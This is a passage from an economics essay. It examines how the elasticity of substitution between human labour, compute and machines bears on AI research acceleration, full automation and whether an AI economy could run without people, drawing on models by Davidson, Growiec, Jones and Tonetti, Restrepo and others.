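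He also argues that substitution becomes easier once firms have had time to reorganise, and that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research within weeks. However, Oberfield and Raval's long-run comparisons of factories still gave elasticities well below 1. A better reason for caution is that the formula has to be applied far outside the range in which it has been tested. Typical studies observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of 10.

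Those studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. So small a survey can't establish the size of the effect, but it shows that the number of researchers is a poor measure of how much thinking they contribute.

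His most interesting objection is that compute is only a means of running experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, both K and L would then grow in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any elasticity, so substitution would hardly matter, and growth could explode when φ + λ is above 1 even if σ were zero.

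The argument fails if useful experiments have to keep pace with the largest models. Better algorithms then reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but they also raise the capability that each experiment has to reach. Some evidence supports this view. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions. Davidson reasonably replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips could support has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If such experiments were a hard limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

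Davidson also points out that companies need only one route to better AI, so if some kinds of progress need few experiments, companies will shift towards them. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI companies could increase effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### Running the formula backwards

The CES formula treats its two inputs alike, so a low σ also limits how much compute can speed up research when the number of researchers stays fixed. For a laboratory whose only computer was a man with an abacus, the formula could have given the absurd result that modern chips would make progress only six times faster.

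A more realistic check uses past growth in compute and labour. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by perhaps three or four. If σ is 0.71 and the two inputs now have equal shares of research costs, compute would have accounted for about 98% of costs in 2012 and its share would have fallen since (author's calculation). In fact, its share has grown.

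This is strong evidence against a low elasticity between raw compute and thinking. It is much weaker evidence against a low elasticity between frontier experiments and thinking, because the number of frontier experiments has not grown by factors of 10. Companies would have had to spend far more on compute just to keep that number steady. The strength of the historical argument therefore depends on which experiments researchers need, which is also where Whitfill and Wu's two versions disagree.

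### Measuring the feedback without knowing σ

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the September 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. In the newer paper, the researchers examine how much more research gets done when AI becomes slightly more capable, and whether that is enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or compute. They do this without choosing a formula for how people, AI and compute combine.

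The answer is a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (extra research from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms)

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. One extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

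Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 index points between early 2025 and the Claude model they use as the end point, which gives about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. However, they expect the return per point to be rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

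The elasticity of substitution still matters because it determines how quickly the benefit of better AI fades as experiments become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to reveal much about σ. With equal shares, it would raise research effort by 33% if σ were 0.5, 41% if it were 1 and 46% if it were 2, and no manager could guess precisely enough to distinguish these. Ten times as many researchers would multiply effort by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3, which are much easier to tell apart (author's calculations). Laboratories may soon be able to run such a test with AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of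 its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### When physical production limits intelligence

Even unlimited progress in AI research would not remove limits elsewhere. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people or AI can do without a body, and a physical sector. They combine the output of the two, I and P, in another CES function:

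Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical output. A car factory, for example, needs both machines and controllers. Smarter controllers reduce waste and raise output, but only until the machines are working as fast as they can. If ρ is negative and I grows without limit, total output levels off at τ^(1/ρ) × P. This is the same calculation as Davidson's, with physical output in place of compute. If the two sectors start out equal and have equal weights, unlimited intelligence would double total output at σ = 0.5 and multiply it by about five at σ = 0.7.

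Kording and Marinescu borrowed this elasticity from Oberfield and Raval's work on machines and labour in manufacturing, which Epoch AI also drew on for research. Their other evidence is indirect. For instance, they note that computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, even though the price of computing fell enormously. That fits complementarity, but slow adoption could also explain it.

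The ceiling also depends on P staying fixed. AI could raise P by designing better robots or running more factories, but Kording and Marinescu expect this to be slow compared with progress in AI itself. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, whereas they estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months.

### From research to mines and chip plants

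None of these elasticities can be used directly in the zero-human test. Whitfill and Wu's σ measures how well thinking replaces compute within research, and Kording and Marinescu's measures how well intelligence replaces physical output. In Kording and Marinescu's model, whether machines can replace people in physical work depends on a third elasticity, between physical capital and physical labour. If both that elasticity and the one between the two sectors are below 1, removing everyone reduces total output to zero, even after AI has taken over every intelligence task.

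The "self-sustaining acceleration" that Cunningham and colleagues study is therefore different from AI independence. Their condition requires AI to improve without any growth in human labour or compute, but people may still be running the power stations and making the chips. An AI population could meet this condition and still be unable to replace worn-out processors without human help.

The research elasticity affects how soon machines might learn the remaining human tasks, and it could matter most after a sudden loss of people. Suppose the AI systems kept their electricity and their chips lasted five years. With Davidson's equal weights, they could do at most 10 years' worth of research at today's pace if σ were 0.5, but up to 160 years' worth if it were 0.83 (author's calculations, ignoring the gradual loss of chips). Even then, compute can replace only some kinds of experiment. To learn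 how to repair a mine's conveyor or keep a chip plant free of dust, the machines would need physical trials, and each would take as long as the equipment and materials required.

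## Checking whether the elasticity stays constant near full automation

The formulas for the three tests hold σ fixed while human labour shrinks towards zero. But estimates of σ are local, describing the production function only near the mix of inputs that firms use today. A CES function assumes the same value applies to every other mix, including one with no human labour. That assumption causes little error when labour falls by 5%, but it can produce a completely wrong answer when labour falls by 99.99%.

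The true elasticity can fall as people become scarce. It can also be higher for a whole economy than for any plant in it, but the reasons for this stop applying when every plant lacks people for the same step. Or it can switch from below 1 to above 1 when machines become able to do the last step that required people.

### How an elasticity of 10 can fall below 1

Barnett's optimistic case assumed an elasticity of 10 between remote and in-person work. An economist who replied to him built a model that starts from nearly the same elasticity but splits production between an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Remote work makes up 99% of the accounting firm's costs and in-person work makes up 1%. The reverse is true of the bricklaying firm. Customers initially spend 34% of their money on accounting and switch easily between the two products, with an elasticity of 10. Inside each firm, remote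 and in-person work are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.25 in one version of the model.

The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average of these two values:

overall σ = w × 10 + (1 − w) × 0.25

The weight w depends on how much the firms differ in their reliance on remote work, like the index χ in Oberfield and Raval's formula for factories. At the start, w is about 0.96, so overall σ is 9.6. As remote work becomes more plentiful, accounting gets cheaper and customers buy more of it. Once nearly everything they buy is accounting, they have little bricklaying left to give up, so w approaches zero and overall σ approaches 0.25, the elasticity within each firm.

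In this model, σ depends only on the ratio of remote to in-person work. A thousandfold increase in remote work therefore has the same effect on σ as a 99.9% loss of in-person work, and the second case is closer to the question of independence from human labour.

| In-person work lost | Overall σ after the loss | Output kept in the two-firm model | Output kept if σ stayed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
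| None | 9.6 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 9.3 | 39% | 39% |
| 99% | 5.4 | 31% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 0.25 | 23% | 31% |
| 99.99% | 0.25 | 3% | 30% |
| All | 0.25 | 0% | 30% |

*Author's calculations from the two-firm model. Remote work stays constant, and both kinds of work can move between firms.*

Until 99% of in-person work is gone, the two versions differ by less than one percentage point of output, so someone watching output data would have almost no warning of what comes next. The elasticity falls below 1 when in-person work is down to about 0.5% of its original level, but output does not collapse immediately, because remote work still earns 98% of income at that point. Remote work is therefore still the main limit on output, and in-person work becomes the bottleneck later.

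The zero in the last row comes entirely from the 1% of in-person work in accounting. If accounting needed no in-person work, overall σ would stay close to 10 and the economy would keep about 31% of its output without people. An estimate of today's elasticity would be nearly the same in both cases.

The starting value is also a poor guide to how much more remote work could raise output. If the elasticity inside the firms is 0.01 instead of 0.25, a thousandfold increase in remote work still raises output about 50-fold, because people can move into accounting, which needs very little in-person work. In another version, the firms are more alike, with in-person work making up a quarter of accounting's costs and three-quarters of bricklaying's. Customers switch even more readily, with an elasticity of 44, so overall σ again starts at about 10, but output levels off at about 2.3 times its initial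 level. In-person work makes up 58% of all inputs at the start, and each unit of accounting needs a quarter of a unit of it, so moving everyone into accounting can support only about 0.58 ÷ 0.25, or 2.3, units of output.

The economist chose the values of 44 and 0.01 to show what is possible, and they are not estimates. The model therefore proves that a high σ can collapse but gives no probability that it will.

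### Elasticities along a supply chain

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, used a different elasticity for each level of production when they modelled the American economy:

| Choice | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Consumers choosing between industries' products | 0.9 |
| Industries choosing between labour and purchased inputs | 0.5 |
| Industries choosing between different purchased inputs | 0.001 |

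They based these values on earlier estimates, including Atalay's, and meant them for shocks lasting one to four years. As a check, they compared how much each industry's sales as a share of GDP vary in the model and in the data. In the data, the standard deviation of annual log changes averages about 0.13. The model gives 0.115 if workers cannot move between industries. If all three elasticities are 0.99, it gives 0.001. The check supports low elasticities in general more than it supports these three values, since other low combinations fit about as well.

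An AI population would have little use for most consumer goods, so the 0.9 elasticity between them would hardly matter to it. It would need chips and power stations, which depend on long supply chains where the relevant elasticities are 0.5 and 0.001.

To see roughly what these two values imply, suppose every stage of a chain spends half its costs on purchased inputs and half on its own labour. One input to the first stage falls to 0.1% of its normal supply, and each later stage depends on the stage before it. With an elasticity of 0.001 between purchased inputs, the others cannot make up for the missing one, so the first stage's output falls to 0.2% of normal. Each later stage's own labour partly compensates for the shortage, so output is 3% of normal at the fifth stage and 51% at the tenth. If the input disappears completely, output is zero at every stage, however long the chain is (author's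 rough calculations).

A long chain can therefore soften a severe shortage of workers but not a complete absence. The softening also depends on later stages keeping their own workers, which they could not do if people disappeared from every stage at once.

Baqaee and Farhi analyse a related case in which every producer needs energy. If some producers need less of it than others, customers can respond to a shortage by buying from those producers. If all producers depend on energy equally, the elasticity between their products drops out of the formula and only the elasticity inside each producer matters. In the two-firm model, equal dependence would make w zero from the beginning. Human repair work could play the same role as energy if every mine, power station and chip plant relied on it to the same degree.

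### How rigid plants can add up to a flexible economy

In 1955, the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy can follow a Cobb-Douglas function, with σ equal to 1, even if no plant in it can substitute machines for workers. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones, 2004) explains how. Each plant needs workers and machines in fixed proportions and has limited capacity, but the proportions differ between plants. When workers become scarce, plants that use a lot of labour close and plants that use more machines and fewer workers replace them, so the economy as a whole substitutes machines for workers.

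The total is exactly Cobb-Douglas only if the plants' efficiency follows a Pareto distribution, in which very high values are rare but there is no upper limit. With other distributions, rigid firms can add up to a function with an elasticity below 1, as in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*.

Jones gets the same result by letting a single producer choose between techniques, without Houthakker's capacity limits. This version is easier to illustrate. Suppose that, across techniques, output per worker is the cube root of machines per worker. One technique gives each worker 1 machine and yields 1 unit of output per worker, another uses 8 machines per worker and yields 2 units, and a third uses 1,000 and yields 10. Within a technique, adding a machine without adding a worker doesn't increase output.

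An economy with 1,000 machines and 1,000 workers makes 1,000 units. If only 125 workers are left, they switch to a technique that uses 8 machines per worker and make 250 units. A single worker running all 1,000 machines would make 10 units. These outputs fit a Cobb-Douglas function (σ = 1) in which machines earn a third of income, even though σ is zero within each technique.

Now suppose every technique includes the same safety inspection, which takes a person half a year for each unit of output. No worker can then produce more than 2 units a year, so techniques with more than 8 machines per worker are useless. The inspection makes no difference while the economy has at least 125 workers, and an economist studying it would correctly measure an elasticity of 1. With fewer workers, the elasticity is zero and output falls in proportion to their number. A single remaining worker would make 2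 units a year instead of 10.

The difference matters most for the minimum-workforce test. With a million machines, the Cobb-Douglas economy could make 250 units with four people. With the shared inspection, it would need 125 people to make the same amount, even with infinitely many machines. In the zero-human test, output is zero in both cases.

Houthakker's result therefore fails if every plant shares a human step, because it needs plants whose output per worker is higher than any given limit, and the shared step sets a limit. Output per worker then behaves like height rather than income, two examples Jones uses to explain the difference between distributions. The chance that the next person to beat the highest income found so far will beat it by more than 5% stays about the same however high that income is. With heights, that chance shrinks as the record rises, because nobody is ten feet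 tall.

There is little evidence about which case applies. Jones cites a study of German and American patents which found that a Pareto distribution fits the most valuable patents well, but a lognormal distribution, which has fewer extreme values, fits the full range better. Patent values are weak evidence about how many machines one technician can look after.

Variety between plants could also make independence come sooner. If at least one technique for making each essential product needs no people, and nothing prevents the machines from copying it, they could survive using only those techniques. The average plant's need for people would then be a poor predictor of the zero-human test's result, because an economy in which 99% of plants need people could still contain every technique an AI population needs.

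### When the last human step disappears

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, describes an elasticity that switches. In his model, a task consists of two sub-tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. Within each sub-task, people and machines are good substitutes. He describes this with one CES function nested inside another. Without the constants that he uses to fix the units, the functions are:

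T = [π × T₁^ε + (1 − π) × T₂^ε]^(1/ε), where ε is below 0

Tᵢ = [πᵢ × Kᵢ^θ + (1 − πᵢ) × Lᵢ^θ]^(1/θ), where θ is above 0 and at most 1

T is the output of the task, and T₁ and T₂ are the outputs of the sub-tasks. Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the machines and people working on sub-task i, and the πs are weights. The elasticity of substitution between the sub-tasks is 1/(1 − ε), which is below 1. The elasticity between people and machines within a sub-task is 1/(1 − θ), which is above 1 and approaches infinity as θ approaches 1.

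Growiec compares partial automation, where machines can do only sub-task 1, with full automation, where they can do both sub-tasks. Even under full automation, firms may still prefer people for sub-task 2.

A small example shows how the two cases diverge. 100 people can each make one unit of either sub-task. A machine can make one unit of sub-task 1 or, under full automation, a quarter of a unit of sub-task 2. The sub-tasks have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5.

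| Machines | Output, partial automation | Labour's share, partial | Output, full automation | Labour's share, full | Output without people, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 67% | 75 | 67% | 11 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 22 |
| 200 | 133 | 67% | 133 | 67% | 44 |
| 900 | 180 | 90% | 289 | 31% | 200 |

*Author's calculations from a simplified version of Growiec's model. Under partial automation, output without people is always zero.*

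With fewer than 100 machines, people work on both sub-tasks. Each new machine frees a person to move from sub-task 1 to sub-task 2, so people and machines are perfect substitutes even though only people can do sub-task 2. Once there are 100 machines, everyone works on sub-task 2, so more machines add only to sub-task 1, and the elasticity between people and machines drops to 0.5.

Under partial automation it stays there. Output cannot exceed 200, and labour's share of income rises towards 100% as people become the bottleneck. Under full automation, firms start using machines for sub-task 2 once there are more than 200 machines. People and machines are then perfect substitutes again, output grows without limit, and labour's share falls towards zero.

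People and machines can therefore be complements in the economy as a whole while being substitutes in every job that both can do. Once machines have taken over all the other sub-tasks, a single sub-task that only people can do is enough to make the two complements. Growiec notes that the result extends to any number of sub-tasks, since sub-task 2 can represent all those that machines cannot yet do.

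### Whether the switch means a jump

In Growiec's model, the economy that people observe changes gradually. Apart from output without people, the first three rows of the table are the same under partial and full automation. At 200 machines, labour's share stops rising and starts falling, but output does not jump. In an appendix, Growiec lets people and machines be imperfect substitutes within each sub-task, and the sharp thresholds become smooth transitions.

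However, output without people can jump. With 900 machines, it is zero if machines cannot do sub-task 2 and 200 if they can do it at a quarter of a person's speed. The size of the jump depends on how fast machines are when they first become able to do sub-task 2. At a hundredth of a person's speed, output would be about 15 (author's calculation). If their speed rose gradually from zero, there would be no jump, just as in the task model when machines do the last tasks badly.

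If machines did sub-task 2 at a hundredth of a person's speed, firms would have no reason to use them for it until they had 1,000 machines. With 900 machines, the economy would produce 180 units, pay 90% of its income to labour and have a measured elasticity of 0.5. An economy that would stop completely without people would have the same figures, so nobody could distinguish the two by estimating σ.

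Whether a task counts as fully automated depends on where one draws its boundary. Growiec contrasts Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, which a team of fifteen founded, and treats Instagram as a case of full automation. But people still build the phones and maintain the data centres that Instagram runs on. Automating every step inside one company leaves the rest of its supply chain as dependent on people as before, and AI independence requires the switch to full automation along the whole chain.

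Growiec also points out that new tasks tend to have more sub-tasks than old ones, and that machines may be unable to do some of these sub-tasks. Full automation could therefore move further away as technology becomes more complex. But only new steps that an AI population needs for its own upkeep would delay its independence.

### Signs that a constant elasticity is failing

The most useful measure to watch is the cost share of the remaining human steps. If σ stays above 1, that share keeps falling as machines become more abundant. In the two-firm model, it falls from 66% to about 2%, then rises once σ drops below 1. After 99.9% of in-person work is lost, the share is 60%, whereas with a constant σ of 10 it would be 0.4%. If the share fell for years and then rose while people still did the same steps, that would be strong evidence that σ had dropped below 1.

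Labour's share could also rise because firms created new human tasks or a union won higher pay. To rule these out, researchers would need to track particular steps in production, such as repairing a chip plant's pumps, and record hours and wages separately. A rising share also doesn't show that machines can't do the work, because in Growiec's model labour's share rises for a while under full automation too.

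Whole industries already show a similar pattern. Baqaee and Farhi find that US industries with slow productivity growth have taken a growing share of sales. They estimate that this and related effects reduced total productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. This shows that σ is below 1 between industries, but not whether σ is changing.

Researchers could check whether σ changes by estimating it separately for plants where labour makes up 50%, 10% and 1% of costs. Under a CES function, a graph of relative spending against relative prices on logarithmic scales is a straight line with a slope of 1 − σ. If the plants use similar technology and the set of automated tasks stays the same, a bend in the line as the labour share falls would mean that σ is not constant.

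Large disruptions are another check, because the damage they do depends on how σ behaves far from normal conditions. Electricity and Walmart each have sales of about 4% of American GDP, but losing most of the electricity supply would do more harm than losing most of Walmart. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi calculate that allowing for the change in oil's share of spending raises the estimated loss of world output from 0.23% to 0.61%. If a strike by a few maintenance workers caused much greater losses than an elasticity measured from small wage changes implies, that elasticity would be a poor guide to the effects of a larger withdrawal of labour.

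The elasticity also depends on which jobs remain. If highly automated plants need different workers, such as inspectors at one and drivers at another, production can shift towards the plants that have the workers they need. This isn't possible when all the plants need the same few electricians and repair technicians.

The trend in the measured elasticity is less informative for now. Growiec cites a study he co-wrote which finds that the American capital-labour elasticity has declined since the 1980s. His model predicts a decline both under partial automation and in the early stage of full automation. He also cites two studies that suggest the elasticity has risen, which his model predicts only at a late stage of full automation. He thinks it very unlikely that this stage has been reached yet.

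None of these signs shows whether machines could do a step that firms still give to people because people are cheaper. Finding out requires running a plant without staff until parts wear out and machines have to replace them.

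## Turning the elasticity into a timetable for the last human tasks

When the task elasticity is 1 or lower, output without people jumps only when machines can do the last essential task. The formulas don't determine when that happens. An economy could spend a century just short of full automation, or go from heavy dependence on human labour to independence within a few years. A timetable also requires knowing how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks and whether they can ever do the last one.

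Jones and Tonetti define the automation rate as the percentage of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. They estimate that the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, an automation rate of about 1.7% a year. The rate in the computer industry was 4.2% a year between 1987 and 2017.

The minimum-workforce formula turns this rate into a timetable. If machines are abundant, the workforce needed for a given output shrinks at a yearly rate of:

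automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

At the historical rate, the number of people needed halves about every 41 years under Leontief, 29 years at σ = 0.3 and 20 years at σ = 0.5. The table shows how long it would take to fall from 10 million, near the low end of Cotra's guess for today, to 1,000, the number in her weaker milestone.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Leontief (σ = 0) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
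|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (American business) | 540 years | 380 years | 270 years |
| 4.2% (computer industry) | 220 years | 150 years | 110 years |
| 20% | 41 years | 29 years | 21 years |
| 50% | 13 years | 9 years | 7 years |

*Author's calculations, assuming a constant automation rate and divisible labour.*

Raising σ from 0 to 0.5 halves the wait, while raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 50% cuts it by a factor of about 40. At σ = 0.3, machines would have to take over about 48% of the remaining human tasks every year to get from 10 million to 1,000 within ten years. For Cotra's ten-year forecast of full self-sufficiency to hold, the industries that make and run AI would have to automate at least that fast, whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

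### Simulations in which automation speeds itself up

A constant automation rate never automates every task, because machines take over only a fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the rate can rise because the economy spends a constant share of its output on research, and new ideas make machines more productive. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. This process is slower than it would otherwise be because new ideas become harder to find and because the human tasks hold back total output when σ is only 0.3.

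The newest full version of the paper, from March 2026, is preliminary, and its numbers may change. It simulates two speeds of machine improvement. At the historical speed, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs, as Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business. At the other speed, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, where their lead over people is 9.5 points a year.

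For each speed, Jones and Tonetti consider three possible outcomes for the hardest tasks. Machines may take over every task by some finite date, they may never take over the last 3%, or the human share may keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

| | Historical speed | Computer industry's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | About 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
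| If machines take over every task | Growth eventually explodes | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If the human share shrinks but never reaches zero | Growth rises towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth eventually slows |

*Simulations by Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 version.*

The equations break down when income becomes infinite, and physical limits would stop growth before then. The 0.5% in the last row is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their tasks. Once machines have made everything else abundant, output can grow no faster than people improve at the last 3% of tasks.

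When the human share shrinks without reaching zero, an index of increasing returns determines whether growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate of total output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With people improving by 0.5% a year and total output growing by 3%, Φ is about 1 at the historical speed and 2 at the computer industry's speed. Both values change with the elasticity, σ. At the historical speed, Φ rises from 0.8 at σ = 0.1 to 1.3 at σ = 0.5, so whether growth explodes depends on the elasticity. At the computer industry's speed, Φ is above 1 even with Leontief production (σ = 0) (author's calculations).

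At the historical speed, Φ is more precisely 0.95, which gives the long-run growth rate of 19%. This rate is sensitive to small changes in Φ, and would be 9% if Φ were 0.9.

The timing has also changed between versions. In the January 2026 draft, income per person in 2060 was 19% above its old trend, while in the March version it is 13% above. Even within the March version, the dates are slightly inconsistent. In the introduction, growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, but a 13% gain by 2060 implies growth of about 2.6% by then if the acceleration is steady (author's calculation). In Jones's May talk, growth at the historical speed was slightly faster again.

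The automation rate, which is based on ChatGPT's answers, is a larger source of uncertainty. If the true rate were half as high, the estimated lead of machines over people in American business would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1.

### What growth data can reveal about independence

At the historical speed, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth rises slowly in all of them, and the limit on automation becomes visible only when the economy gets close to it. Past growth is no more informative, since American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years while machines took over most of the tasks that people used to do.

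Yet the three cases give very different results in the zero-human test. In the case where machines eventually take over every task, the model assumes they can do even the hardest one from the first day of the simulation, but so badly that firms keep paying people to do it. Output without people is therefore positive throughout and rises as machines improve. If 3% of tasks always need people, output without them is zero at every date. The same is true if the human share shrinks without vanishing, because machines are so bad at the hardest tasks that no finite number of machines could do them all (author's calculations).

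Growth can therefore explode without AI becoming independent of human labour. At the computer industry's speed, with a human share that shrinks but never reaches zero, income approaches infinity before 2060 in an economy that would still produce nothing without people. Machines might also become productive enough to replace themselves decades before firms found it worthwhile to do without their last workers, and growth data would show nothing unusual when machines reached that point.

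Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the prediction in its title on an essay by Jones. Even if the prediction is right, it does not show that AI independence is equally far away.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building, for at least several decades. Researchers could test robots every year on a fixed list of such jobs, including ones for which no firm would yet use a robot, and record how long the robots take and what they cost. The results would show whether robots were gradually getting better at these jobs or still could not do them at all.

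### Why the elasticity may not matter in the long run

Restrepo reaches a conclusion that holds for any elasticity. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power will eventually be enough for AI systems to do any kind of work, including physical work through machines they control, and that computing power will grow without limit.

Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, the kind that output needs in order to keep growing. Suppose that only people repaired power lines. As computing power grew, the economy would have more and more of everything else but the same amount of repair work. An extra repair would become so valuable that it paid to use computing power for it, however inefficiently. If all work is bottleneck work, output then follows a simple rule:

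output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

The constant A is the output from one unit of computing power. The elasticity affects A but not the form of the rule, in which people and computers add up. The share of output that would remain without people is therefore computing power divided by the sum in brackets. This share rises gradually as computing power grows, even if the tasks combine in the Leontief form.

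This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those estimates, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all computers. If AI could do every task today but needed as much computing power as a brain, the world's computers could produce at most about 0.001% of total output without people. Computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace computers would take roughly 45 to 60 years to match the brains (author's calculations). The wait would be shorter if computing power grew faster or if most tasks needed less than a brain uses.

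Restrepo assumes that machines can do every task, which is the point in dispute between Cotra and Lee. If even one bottleneck task were impossible for machines, however much computing power they had, output without people would stay at zero. He therefore shows that the elasticity loses its importance once machines can do everything, without showing that they will ever reach that point.

Restrepo also does not expect growth to explode. In his basic model, which leaves out scientific research, output eventually grows exactly as fast as computing power. If AI takes over research too, technology improves at a rate that depends on how fast computing power grows, which adds to growth. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model extra output pays for more machines and more research, so growth can feed on itself and explode once machines take over every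 task.

### How difficult the hardest task is

Whether full automation arrives depends on how difficult the hardest human tasks are. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. In its model, machines can do every task up to some level of difficulty, and that level rises exponentially. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines reach it at a finite date; otherwise, some tasks always remain for humans. Korinek and Suh note that the brain's computing capacity is finite, which supports the idea of a maximum.

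In the model, tasks are complements, and machines are as productive as people at every task they can do. At full automation, wages and the return on machines can each take only one value. With σ at 0.3 and 99% of tasks automated, wages can be anywhere from 1 to about 720 times what a machine would earn in a fully automated economy, depending on how many machines there are per worker (author's calculation). When machines can do the last 1%, wages must equal what a machine earns.

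Actual wages need not jump, however, because they may already have fallen to 1. This happens when the automation share exceeds machines' share of the total number of machines and workers. With nine machines per worker, for example, the threshold is 90%. Above it, there are too few machines to do every task they are capable of, so people do some of those tasks too. Although output would still be zero without people, an extra worker then adds only as much as an extra machine, as in Growiec's model when machines are few.

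Wages can collapse while AI still depends on human labour. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, AI quickly automates a large block of jobs but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then recover once the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

In two other scenarios, full automation arrives after 5 and 20 years, and growth is about ten times faster than in a business-as-usual scenario. Korinek and Suh assumed these dates, taking them from the range that AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. They use the model to work out the consequences of a timetable, so its results are not evidence for one.

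Society may also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep rising even after machines became able to do everything. But an AI population would not need priests, so these jobs would not affect its independence.

### When people train their replacements

People's own work may supply what machines need to learn the last tasks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which doing a task generates data about it, and more data make machines better at it. If data from one task are useless for any other, the economy moves towards full automation in the long run when:

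σ ≤ 1/η

Here η describes the returns to data, or how machines' productivity at a task grows as data accumulate. If η is 1 or less, full automation follows whenever tasks are complements. At σ = 0.3, the condition fails only if η is above 3.3.

A low elasticity therefore makes full automation more certain. When tasks are poor substitutes, the economy has to keep doing the ones that machines do badly, which generates data that machines can learn from. If tasks are good substitutes, firms can concentrate on the ones that machines already do well, and machines may never learn the rest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, a low elasticity slows automation because it holds back the output that pays for research. Economists do not know which effect is stronger.

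If data can spill over from any task to any other, directly or through a chain of related tasks, full automation follows at any elasticity. For example, data from loading lorries might help a robot learn to stack shelves, and data from stacking shelves might help it learn to repair machinery.

The inevitable outcome may still be a long way off. With a fixed number of machines, the human share of tasks eventually shrinks as a power law, which is much slower than falling by a constant percentage each year. For example, if the share were 10% after 10 years and then fell in inverse proportion to time, it would reach 1% after 100 years and 0.1% after 1,000. If the number of machines can grow, output reaches infinity in finite time in this model too.

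In this model, people keep the last tasks because they cost less than machines that could do the same work. But if people disappeared before machines had learned an essential task, machines would lose their main source of data about it and would have to learn from old records or by trial and error.

The theorem also assumes that enough data can make a machine good at any task. Lee's doubts about robot hands are partly doubts about this assumption, because more data does not make a motor last longer.

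### Why firms may stop at partial automation

Even if machines could do a whole task, automating all of it might not be worth the cost. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied 420 tasks in 263 occupations that involve computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. They ran experiments to measure the cost of making a vision system more accurate, and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how much accuracy each task requires.

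Accuracy gets more expensive as it rises. Suppose, for illustration, that each halving of the error rate multiplies the cost by ten. A system that is 99% accurate would then cost about 2,000 times as much as one that is 90% accurate. A firm may do better to buy the cheaper system and pay someone to handle the difficult cases. Li and colleagues find that this partial automation is the cheapest choice for many tasks, even in the long run.

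If each firm has to develop its own system, it is worth automating only work that accounts for about 11% of the pay now going to such tasks, and most of that automation is partial. If all firms share one system, that figure rises sharply, and firms that adopt the system usually automate most of the task and leave a small part to people.

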